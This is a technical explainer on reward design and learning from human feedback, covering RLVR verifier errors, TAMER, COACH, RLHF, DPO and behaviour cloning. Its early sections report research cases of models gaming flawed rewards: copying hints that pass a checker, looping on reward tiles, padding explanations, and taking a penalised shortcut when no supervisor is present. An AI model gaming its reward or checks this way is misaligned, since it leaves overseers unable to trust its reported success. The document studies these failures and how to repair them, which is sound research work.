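In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. Their checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so a model that copied the hint would pass. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

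Let p be the share of answers the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). With a dot for the rate of change, this share falls when

p·q̇ > (1 − q)·ṗ

The left side is the correctness lost as more of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more answers. If p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 50% to 60%, the reward goes up, but the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 28%.

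The process can reinforce itself, because each update reinforces whatever the checker accepts, and wrong answers are reinforced more strongly when they make up a larger share of what it accepts. Learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones may also make the model more or less likely to give the wrong answers that pass. In a simpler simulation where 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both improved for as long as the researchers ran it. Starting from 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and from 50% it fell throughout.

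Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted a set of gridworlds in which the agent receives one reward and the experimenter keeps a hidden score that measures the intended behaviour. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps, but it earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off a single arrow. They earned about 22 points but had a hidden score near 0, while a boat completing laps would have a hidden score close to 50. The untrained models had scored near the minimum on both measures, so training created the gap between reward and hidden score without necessarily making the behaviour worse.

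A much larger model that completed laps without this training earned 24 points on the same reward. The reward for completing laps is almost the same as for stepping back and forth, which makes it close to underspecified in Rani and colleagues' sense, and the smaller models kept the first strategy that earned reward. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for single steps, prompting for exploration, lengthening the agent's memory and adding randomness, but none of these got the models to abandon the strategies they had settled on in the flawed environments.

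Model size had a less consistent effect than the premise implies. In another gridworld, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes the penalty. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with about 25 points and a hidden score of 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 points and a hidden score of about 25, so both scores rose and the gap between them stayed at about 15.

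An agent can behave badly even when its reward is correct. In a gridworld where the reward matched the hidden score exactly, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, because ending the run early lost them less reward than wandering about.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, come closest to identifying which flaws matter. Their model explained why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that decided it, such as the user's role. The system had only 124,416 possible inputs, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered and score every explanation. They deliberately weakened several checkers and measured how often each one preferred the worse of two explanations, then trained 4-billion-parameter models against them. The model's true score started at 0.73.

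| What the checker rewards | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0% | 0.87 |
| The exact score, with some features lumped together | 3% | 0.84 and 0.81 in two runs |
| The share of deciding features named | 13% | 0.69 |
| Whether the named features settle the decision | 21% | 0.67 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 50% | 0.71 |

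The checkers in the third and fourth rows don't penalize extra features, so the model padded its explanations. One explanation from late in training named eight features when only three had determined the outcome. Under the checker in the fourth row, the reported score reached 0.94 while the true score fell. The last checker ranks explanations no better than chance but did less damage, because it soon gave every answer full marks and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

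Lumping features together did little harm because it hardly changed which explanation ranked higher. This result fits the ranking test for rewards. The fourth checker did damage in all ten repeat runs, which used different models and software, and in seven the damage was clearly larger than chance. The size of the damage varied too much for Arunkumar and colleagues to predict.

All these researchers chose or built environments with a known flaw, so their results show what happens when an agent is trained on a flawed reward, not how common flawed rewards are. The results support a narrower premise than the original: optimisation exposes a flaw when the agent can find bad behaviour that the reward scores about as high as good behaviour, or higher. Without another measure of success, an engineer who sees the reward climbing can't tell whether the agent has found such behaviour.

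### Repairing the reward

Fixing a flawed reward instead of replacing it still requires information from outside the training record. Moya and colleagues prove that a checker's verdicts are the same whether all the answers it accepts are right or some are wrong, so no analysis of that record can distinguish the two cases. They label a sample of the accepted answers as correct or incorrect and use the labels to push the model away from the incorrect ones. With labels on a quarter of accepted answers, the model that had ended at 2.2% correct reached 95.2%. The digit task has known answers, so the labels contained no mistakes.

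Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, repair the way the agent reads the reward. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, gathered in the environment the designer had in mind. If w* stands for the true weights on features such as grass and dirt, and w̃ for the weights the designer wrote, they assume

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × the average true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the design environment)

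A designer is more likely to write a reward that works well where they expect to use it, and β sets how reliable the designer is. The agent infers which true weights the written ones might stand for.

In the main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and forgets that lava exists. No weight on lava would have changed the robot's behaviour in the design environment, so the written reward gives no evidence of whether lava is good or bad. The robot treats both as possible, plans for the worst and goes around the lava. In simulation, this robot ran into lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It still did better when neither robot had a lava sensor and both received only raw measurements, though both did worse when a terrain classifier processed the measurements first.

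Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they tested the method with simulated designers rather than people.

The Hungry Thirsty results suggest that the method would help with rewards that work on the easiest layouts but not on all of them, which 11 of the 30 participants wrote. An agent told that its designer had only easy layouts in mind could rely less on the reward elsewhere. Five participants' rewards failed even on the easiest layouts, and in those cases the agent would treat the designer's mistake as evidence of what the designer wanted.

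Testing the reward before training could catch some of those. Muslimani and colleagues propose one such test, the trajectory alignment coefficient, which relies on a person's ranking of runs. The ranking can be short. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 ranked runs agreed closely with scores based on 1,200. Practitioners choosing between rewards took about 330 seconds with the score and 660 without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction, and the times don't include ranking the runs. Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one.

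In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), people decide what the reward should measure, and their answers to a series of comparisons set the weights. In the 40 km example, the unknown weight is C, the penalty for a crash when each kilometre earns 1 point. The first question might be whether a person would rather stay at home or use a service that crashes once every 500,000 km. If they would rather stay at home, C is above 500,000. If C could be anything up to a million, ten such questions narrow it to a range of about 1,000.

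Shi and Knox prove that the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. Every question divides the weights that are still possible, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. This means that if a careless answer rules out the true weights, no later answer will reveal the mistake.

Engineers have also begun to use language models for the trial and error of reward design. In a method called Eureka, a language model reads a task description and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions. A program trains an agent on each one. The language model then receives the best agent's score and a record of how each part of that agent's reward changed during training, and writes a new batch of reward functions.

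*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a model that analyzes videos of the agents. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to push a package to a target. Agents trained on Eureka's rewards threw it there instead. With the new method, the humanoid also found an unintended solution at first, leaning its torso on the box. It delivered the package every time, so the numerical score could not rise any further, but the video model detected that the hands weren't making firm contact, and later rewards required both hands on the box.

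Across four humanoid tasks, agents trained on hand-written rewards scored 0.25 out of 1 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's rewards and 0.70 for the new method's. GPT-4.1 gave these ratings and GPT-5 guided the search, so the two models may make the same mistakes. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Lee and colleagues trained agents on eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds but used the benchmark's hand-written rewards unchanged.

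The widest comparison of such methods is BIRD, a benchmark released with *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026). It puts 14 published methods into one framework so that researchers can test them with the same training budget. The paper notes, citing earlier work, that rewards written by language models "typically far surpass human-written ones". It also tests 30 refinements to the search and finds that only four clearly help.

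Two of the paper's authors then watched recordings of the trained agents and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had done it in the way they expected. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward that comes with the benchmark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

This result comes from a flaw in the hand-designed reference reward rather than a failure of rewards written by language models. The language models never saw the reference reward's code. The researchers also scripted two policies themselves, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked on the spot, and these earned about as much. A search that keeps whatever scores highest on the reference reward will tend to inherit its flaw, no matter who or what writes the candidate rewards.

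Only two people rated naturalness, both of them authors, and unnatural movement isn't always unwanted. A warehouse owner, for example, may not care how a robot walks. The raters also agreed less about naturalness than about whether the agent had done the task, although on HumanoidBench they gave the lowest naturalness rating 70 times out of 73. A clearer example is a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. It did well on its reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

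Language models save engineers much of the trial and error, but someone still has to define success. Eureka uses a score, while Lee and colleagues' method uses a written instruction and a model's assessment of a video. Judging success from video can be unreliable. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that human ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark score for a robot arm on a table (0.78) but poorly for humanoids (0.26) and for robots that assist patients (0.36), because forces and speeds are hard to see.

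### Whether human input misses by less

Even if every criticism of written rewards is right, it doesn't follow that an engineer should switch to human input. Showing that human input "misses by less" requires evidence about both methods, and the failures of written rewards are evidence about only one. Booth and colleagues found that 53% of rewards failed in the game Hungry Thirsty, but they didn't ask for labels or demonstrations, so we can't know how many sets of those would have failed in the same game.

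Human input may also share some of the same faults. Booth and colleagues point to earlier work in which non-experts giving feedback to an agent also judged single steps and ignored how rewards add up, so changing the format may not remove the mistake. When Rani and colleagues used goals instead of rewards, participants found goals easier and spent 82 seconds on each instead of 149, but were no more accurate. Goals aren't labels or demonstrations, but the result is a reason not to assume that a format that feels natural to people also expresses what they want.

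The successful repairs offer more support for human input. Labels on a quarter of accepted answers rescued Moya and colleagues' model, and a person's ranking of 12 runs can expose a bad reward before training. In both cases, however, the extra information corrects a written reward that stays in use. These results support adding human judgement to a written reward, but they don't show that it should replace the reward.

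A direct test would give two groups of equally skilled people the same task and the same number of hours. One group would write and revise a reward, and the other would label, demonstrate or take over from the agent. Both agents would get the same amount of training, and people outside both groups would judge them in situations neither group had seen. The choice of judges and measures could decide the result. In a driving task, for example, counting only completed trips would favor a reward written for completing trips, while judges who prefer cars that drive the way the demonstrators do would favor the demonstrations.

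## Learning from human labels

A learning algorithm can't use a label such as "good" until an engineer decides what it means. Suppose the car on the 40 km trip slows down for a bend and the person watching presses an approval button. The press might mean that slowing down was the right decision, that the car is driving better than it did ten minutes ago, or that the last second of driving has earned a point. Each meaning calls for a different algorithm, and choosing the wrong one can make the car behave strangely even when the labels are sensible.

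People can label single actions, whole runs or pairs of short clips. These are the main readings of each:

| What the person labels | What the label might mean | What the agent should then do |
|---|---|---|
| One action, good or bad | The action is good, later effects included | Pick the action with the highest predicted approval |
| One action, good or bad | The action is better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour | Take the action more or less often |
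| One action, good or bad | The step earned a reward | Maximise the sum of rewards |
| A whole run, success or failure | The run earned the success reward | Maximise the chance of success |
| Two clips, one preferred | The preferred clip has the higher return | Learn a reward from the choices, then maximise it |
| Two clips, one preferred | The preferred clip contains better decisions | Make the best decision in each state |

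Labels on whole runs are the easiest to interpret. Kong and Yang's *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot learning to do a backflip, where a teacher watches each attempt and labels it 1 for success or 0 for failure. These labels are as sparse as a success reward from a sensor. Labels on single actions and short clips give the algorithm more information but are harder to interpret.

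### TAMER: approval as a verdict on the action

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. TAMER turns the signal into a number h and learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts it for each action in each state. In its simplest form, the update after each signal is

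Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + η [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. This is the Q-learning update with γ set to 0, so the agent doesn't look ahead. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because the trainer already has. For example, a trainer who disapproves when the car speeds up before a bend is anticipating the bend. Because the label already accounts for later effects, most of the credit assignment problem disappears.

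The remaining difficulty is reaction time. People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and at ten steps a second the car has taken another two to eight actions by then. TAMER therefore divides the signal among the recent steps. When the trainer gives no signal, TAMER changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

The agent also needs less deliberate exploration than one might expect. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the agent's predicted approval for that action eventually falls below its prediction for another, and the agent tries that one. This fails when the trainer doesn't know about a good action.

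In two test tasks, people without technical training taught TAMER agents a good policy in fewer episodes than standard RL algorithms needed. But the trainer's knowledge limits how good the agent can get, as Knox and Stone acknowledge.

### Circling for praise

Why not simply use approval as the reward r in an ordinary RL algorithm? Take the 40 km trip in four legs of 10 km, and suppose the trainer gives 1 point for each leg towards the destination and takes off half a point for each leg back. At kilometre 30, the car can drive on, earn 1 point and end the run. Or it can turn round, lose half a point, earn 1 point for driving back to kilometre 30, and then do the same again. If V is the value of doing this forever,

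V = −0.5 + γ(1 + γV), which gives V = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, V is about 2.1, which is more than the single point for arriving. The car therefore drives back and forth between kilometres 20 and 30 and never arrives, as it does for any γ above about 0.82. A TAMER agent compares 1 for arriving with −0.5 for turning back, so it continues to the destination.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem and trace it to a tendency they observed in people to give more positive reward than negative. If the trainer took off a full point for each leg back, the gains and losses would cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and circling would earn nothing. But trainers who don't know how the algorithm adds up their signals have no reason to balance them exactly.

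Knox and Stone (2014) later found that the problem shrinks, and sometimes goes away, when the task never ends. If each arrival immediately starts a new trip, the car earns 1 point per leg by driving on and an average of only a quarter point by shuttling. After changing tasks in this way, they got an algorithm called VI-TAMER to look ahead successfully using rewards from human trainers, which they describe as a first.

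Kong and Yang also treat approval as reward, but every run in their setting has the same number of steps, so the agent can't earn more by making a run longer. It might still prefer moving back and forth to reaching its destination, unless the teacher also approves of standing still there. They allow for mistakes by assuming that the teacher judges any action correctly with a probability of more than ½ + Δ. Their bound on the number of labels needed grows with 1/Δ², so it is nine times as high for a teacher who is right 60% of the time as for one who is right 80% of the time.

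### COACH: approval relative to the agent's usual behaviour

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people recruited online to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones, and to rate each step from −50 to 50. Some people saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, others a good dog that took the shortest permitted route, and others an "alright" dog that took a detour. In the last of three rounds, every dog took the detour.

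Everyone saw the same first step in that round but rated it differently. The average rating was 9.8 among people who had been watching the bad dog, −10.8 among those who had been watching the good dog, and −18.3 among the "alright" group, who had already seen the same detour twice. The good-dog and "alright" groups didn't differ significantly from each other, but both differed from the bad-dog group. So people approve of an action when it improves on what the agent has been doing, and they can later disapprove of the same action.

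This pattern matches a quantity called the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the current policy would do in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the trainer values crossing the green squares at 2, the detour at 6 and the shortest route at 9. While the dog nearly always crosses the green squares, the detour's advantage is 6 − 2 = 4. Once the dog nearly always takes the shortest route, the detour's advantage drops to 6 − 9 = −3. The shortest route's advantage falls towards 0 as the dog adopts it, which would explain why trainers gradually stop praising good behaviour.

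MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this reading and called it COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It belongs to a family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly. Normally, a learned component called the critic estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. In COACH the trainer's signal f takes the place of that estimate:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

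Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy π, α is the step size, and the last factor is the direction to change θ to make the action more likely. Approval makes the action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and giving no feedback leaves the policy unchanged.

In a test on a small wheeled robot, COACH picked an action every 33 milliseconds from a camera image. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer taught in stages, partly because it forgot earlier lessons.

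The forgetting happens because TAMER treats the size of a reward as the trainer's level of approval for an action. The trainer first rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying near the ball. Later, a single mild reward for staying was lower than TAMER had predicted, so the predicted approval for staying dropped below that for moving forward, and the robot drove off just after being praised for staying. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the action. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew which teaching strategies COACH could exploit, so we can't tell from this result how an ordinary user would fare.

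COACH's convergence guarantee is also conditional. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage exactly. The advantage depends on the agent's policy, which a trainer can't see and has to guess from watching. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version for neural networks in which the feedback can only be −1, 0 or 1. These values give the direction of the policy change but not its size, so a clumsy turn and a near-collision count the same.

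### Learning from comparisons

Rating actions one by one requires a steady standard, and the dog experiment suggests that people don't keep one. Choosing the better of two clips asks less of them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such choices into the method that RLHF grew out of. Researchers had learned from comparisons before, but on much smaller problems, often with features they had picked by hand. The method runs four processes:

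1. The agent acts in its environment, and a program records it.
2. The program shows a person two clips, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or skips the pair.
3. A supervised learning algorithm fits a reward model to all the choices so far.
4. An RL algorithm improves the policy, using the reward model's output as the reward.

The processes run side by side, so the person keeps seeing fresh clips as the agent improves.

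The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let R_A and R_B be the sums of the predicted rewards over clips A and B. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The chance depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50% when the sums are equal, 73% with a lead of 1, and 95% with a lead of 3. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win in much the same way.

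To fit the reward model, the algorithm minimises the sum of −log P over the choices people made. Suppose A's total is 2 higher than B's, so the model predicts A with 88% probability. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.13 and the model barely changes. If they choose B, the loss is 2.13, and the update, which raises B's total and lowers A's, is about seven times as strong. People sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This limits how much a mistaken answer can change the model when it gave the other option a high probability.

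Comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both sums equally, so the predictions stay the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that this constant can change the best policy. If each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 makes each step's reward +1, and the best policy is then never to arrive, as with the praise-collecting car. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing every rule that ended a run early and by rescaling the rewards to average zero.

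### What comparisons taught the agents

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the benchmark's own reward from the agent and used it only to score the results. Most labels came from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per choice.

With 700 human labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A four-legged robot called Ant did better with human labels than with artificial ones computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In the Atari games, 5,500 human labels gave mixed results. The agent beat its RL baseline at the racing game Enduro because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but it never got past the first level in Qbert. The researchers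 ran each task only once with human labels, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Christiano and colleagues scored the agents in these benchmarks with a handwritten reward, so the results show that a few hundred or a few thousand human choices can replace such a reward, but give little evidence about intent. Behaviours that had no existing reward are a more relevant test. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers supplied these labels themselves and offered videos as evidence, so nobody has measured how a handwritten reward would have compared.

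Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered, this time using only artificial labels computed from the true reward. When all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task, and maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores, even when the scores were exact, because the scale of the scores varied so much.

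Labels also can't reflect what the labeller can't see. The original robotics rewards penalized large torques at the joints. Christiano and colleagues dropped this penalty because torque isn't visible in a video.

### Two clips with the same return

The Bradley-Terry formula needs a score for each clip, and Christiano and colleagues used the return within the clip. This ignores where the clip begins and ends. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, even though nearly everyone would pick the one in which the agent gets closer.

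Knox and colleagues propose scoring clips by regret instead, which measures how much worse the agent has done than it could have. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − [ return within the clip + V*(end) ]

where V* is the best return available from a state. If the agent starts five steps from the goal, V*(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal leave it three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away from it leave it seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting minus the regret into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that the person prefers the clip with the steps towards the goal.

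Their driving example shows why this matters for safety. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall. In the other, a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's return, but the first clip ends before the crash, so the car about to crash has the higher return.

The two readings also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose waiting behind a lorry earns 0, while overtaking on a bend either gains 11 or loses 10, with equal odds. Overtaking is better on average, but it would be worse if the gain were only 9. A person who judges clips by return and never makes a mistake ranks lucky overtaking first, waiting second and unlucky overtaking last whether the gain is 11 or 9, so their labels can't reveal which decision is right, however many they give. A person who judges by regret ranks the decisions themselves, and Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels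 of this kind always identify the best policies.

The problem arises only when clips show fragments of runs. When two clips cover whole runs with the same starting state and predictable results, the readings agree because there is nothing before or after the clips to count.

### Which reading fits people's choices

To study how people choose between clips of behavior, Knox and colleagues taught online participants a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Rewards were in dollars. For example, the van gained $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

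| How the formula scores a clip | Average loss on people's choices |
|---|---|
| No score, always 50% | 0.69 |
| Return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicts people's answers better than return does, but neither predicts them well. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for return. People can label by regret only if they can recognise a good decision. In this study, the researchers had shown participants the true rewards and let them practise, and bad moves were easy to spot in the game.

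The researchers next tested whether the better reading also produces better agents. With about 180 labels or more, both readings produced good agents, and those from the regret reading were usually slightly better. With between 18 and 91 labels, the regret reading led to near-optimal policies more often, although the researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the return reading. Without those clips, the return reading produced agents that did worse than random behaviour.

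Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain why the return reading could work so well in practice even if people judge by regret. They argue that the algorithm then learns the advantage of each action compared with the best possible one, rather than a reward. In the example with the goal, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that maximises the sum of these advantages still behaves correctly, because the best action in every state scores 0 and no sequence can total more than 0. It even learns faster, since it can see immediately from each advantage whether the action was right.

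Small errors in the learned scores cause problems when an agent treats the scores as rewards. If the scores in some loop of actions add up to more than 0, the agent repeats that loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than 0, it heads for an exit even when it should keep going. In 75 of 1,080 runs in small gridworlds, treating the scores as rewards performed differently from taking the highest-scoring action. The sign of the highest-scoring loop's total correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those 75. All the labels were artificial and followed the regret formula, so the experiment shows what happens if people judge by regret, but not how often they do.

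The regret interpretation also fits better with how companies train chatbots. In the systems that Knox and colleagues discuss, the algorithm optimizes the score of each reply separately and ignores the rest of the conversation, as if the discount factor γ were 0. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a reply affects what the user asks next. But it is correct if the score is an advantage, which already includes those effects.

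### Skipping the reward model

If the labels already reveal which action is best in each state, the reward model and the RL stage seem unnecessary. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) drops both. It relies on an identity from a version of RL in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random. There, the log of the probability that the best policy gives an action equals the action's advantage:

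log π*(a | s) = A*(s, a)

The regret reading scores a clip by the sum of its advantages, so the policy's own log-probabilities can take their place. Without discounting and a scale factor, the loss for one comparison is

CPL loss = −log σ( Σ log π(a | s) over the preferred clip − Σ log π(a | s) over the other clip )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula written in terms of the difference. Suppose the policy steps towards the goal with a probability of 0.9 and away from it with a probability of 0.1. For the two-step clips, the difference is 2 log 9, and the formula predicts the choice of the clip with the steps towards the goal at odds of 81 to 1. Training on comparisons pushes the policy towards probabilities that predict what people chose. The clips can start in different places. CPL does need people to judge by regret, and it needs clips that cover the situations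 the agent will meet, because the agent never tries anything out during this training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual method of this kind for language models, starts from the return reading. RLHF normally looks for a policy that earns a high reward r without straying far from a reference policy π_ref, which is the model before this stage of training. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best such policy is

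π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where β sets the price of straying and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Turned round, this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) would be hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to one prompt, so it cancels. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, what remains is

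DPO loss = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

The loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. With β = 1, a model that has doubled the preferred answer's probability and halved the rejected one's assigns an 80% probability to the person's choice. A model that has halved the preferred answer's probability and cut the rejected one's to an eighth of its original value also assigns 80%, so its loss is the same.

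DPO assumes that both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, which holds for chatbots but usually not for clips of a car. Like the reward models it replaces, it also assumes that one score per answer can explain all the choices. When many raters disagree, their pooled choices can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no set of scores can fit that.

### When a reward model is worth training

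DPO and a reward model can learn from the same human comparisons, and the reward model adds no information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with DPO and training through a reward model produce the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy implies. Yet the paper notes that academic, industry and open-source evaluations have consistently found that training through a reward model works better.

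To find out why, the researchers trained models to summarise online posts, using Pythia, a family of openly available language models. One group of models learned directly from human comparisons with DPO. For the other group, the researchers trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post, and used the reward model to pick the best and the worst. They then ran DPO on these pairs with the same settings, so the two groups differed only in their training data. The second group's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or a small share of them. The reward model could even improve a model that had already learned directly from the same comparisons.

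Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no further difference, which suggests that the extra samples didn't help simply by being more numerous. The advantage remained when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, so it didn't depend on training the reward model on more varied data.

The explanation that was not ruled out is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. In a maze, for example, a model can recognise a good route just by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall. To produce one, it has to know the right turn at every junction, and a limited set of comparisons may not cover them all. A reward model learns the simple rule and RL then works out the turns, whereas DPO has to learn the turns from the comparisons. Consistent with this, a reward model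 much smaller than the summarising model picked summaries almost as well as one of equal size.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging an output is as hard as producing it. The researchers first cut the summaries to two words, which left hardly anything to plan, and using a reward model gained only about one percentage point. They then replaced the judge with a formula that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. To predict that score, a reward model practically has to learn the reference text, and a model that has learned it can output it directly. The reward model gave no improvement in this second test.

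The evidence is good for this task but narrow, since it comes from one kind of writing, one family of models and mostly one automated judge. Swamy and colleagues say they can't conclusively rule out the other explanations. They expect a larger advantage in tasks that need longer planning, but they didn't test this.

A reward model is therefore preferable when good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to produce, and comparisons are limited. Driving 40 km probably fits that description, since seeing that a car is following a lorry too closely is far easier than controlling the car. Learning the policy directly makes more sense for short decisions, or when there are enough comparisons to determine the right action in nearly every state, because it then reaches much the same policy without a second model or an RL stage.

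## Learning from human actions

A person who can do the task can show the agent what to do, as well as judge what it has done. The simplest way to use this is behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to predict the person's action in each recorded state. For a state s and a human action a_h, the loss is

BC loss = −log π(a_h | s)

which is small when the policy gives the person's action a high probability. Behaviour cloning needs no reward, Q values or trial and error. It can still fail badly with good demonstrations. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, Peng and colleagues recorded people who reached their destination on 97% of trips. A policy cloned from 30,000 steps of this driving got there on 7%.

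### Small errors and unfamiliar states

Suppose a policy is cloned from recordings of a skilled driver who stays in the middle of the lane. The policy makes a small steering error, and the car ends up half a metre to the right. The driver was never there, so no recording shows how to get back, and the policy's next action may well take the car further off.

The cost of this can grow with the square of the trip's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, and a bad step costs at most 1, then over T steps

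cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

One factor of T is there because a longer trip has more chances for an error, and the other because one error can spoil every step after it. The 40 km trip has 24,000 steps. With one error per million steps, about 2.4% of trips contain an error, and on average half the trip remains when it happens. If the car never recovers, the average is 0.024 × 12,000 = 288 bad steps per trip. If it always recovers within 20 steps, the average is at most about 0.5.

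More demonstrations don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train a program to steer a kart in a racing game, and it didn't improve as they added laps by a human player. The laps were all much alike, so none showed how to recover from the program's mistakes. In a Super Mario game, a program trained the same way often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so the recordings never showed what to do right next to an obstacle.

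### DAgger: asking about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation", to collect the missing examples:

1. The expert does the task, and a policy learns to copy the recording.
2. The policy does the task, and the expert states the correct action for each state it reaches.
3. The policy trains again on all the data so far, old and new.
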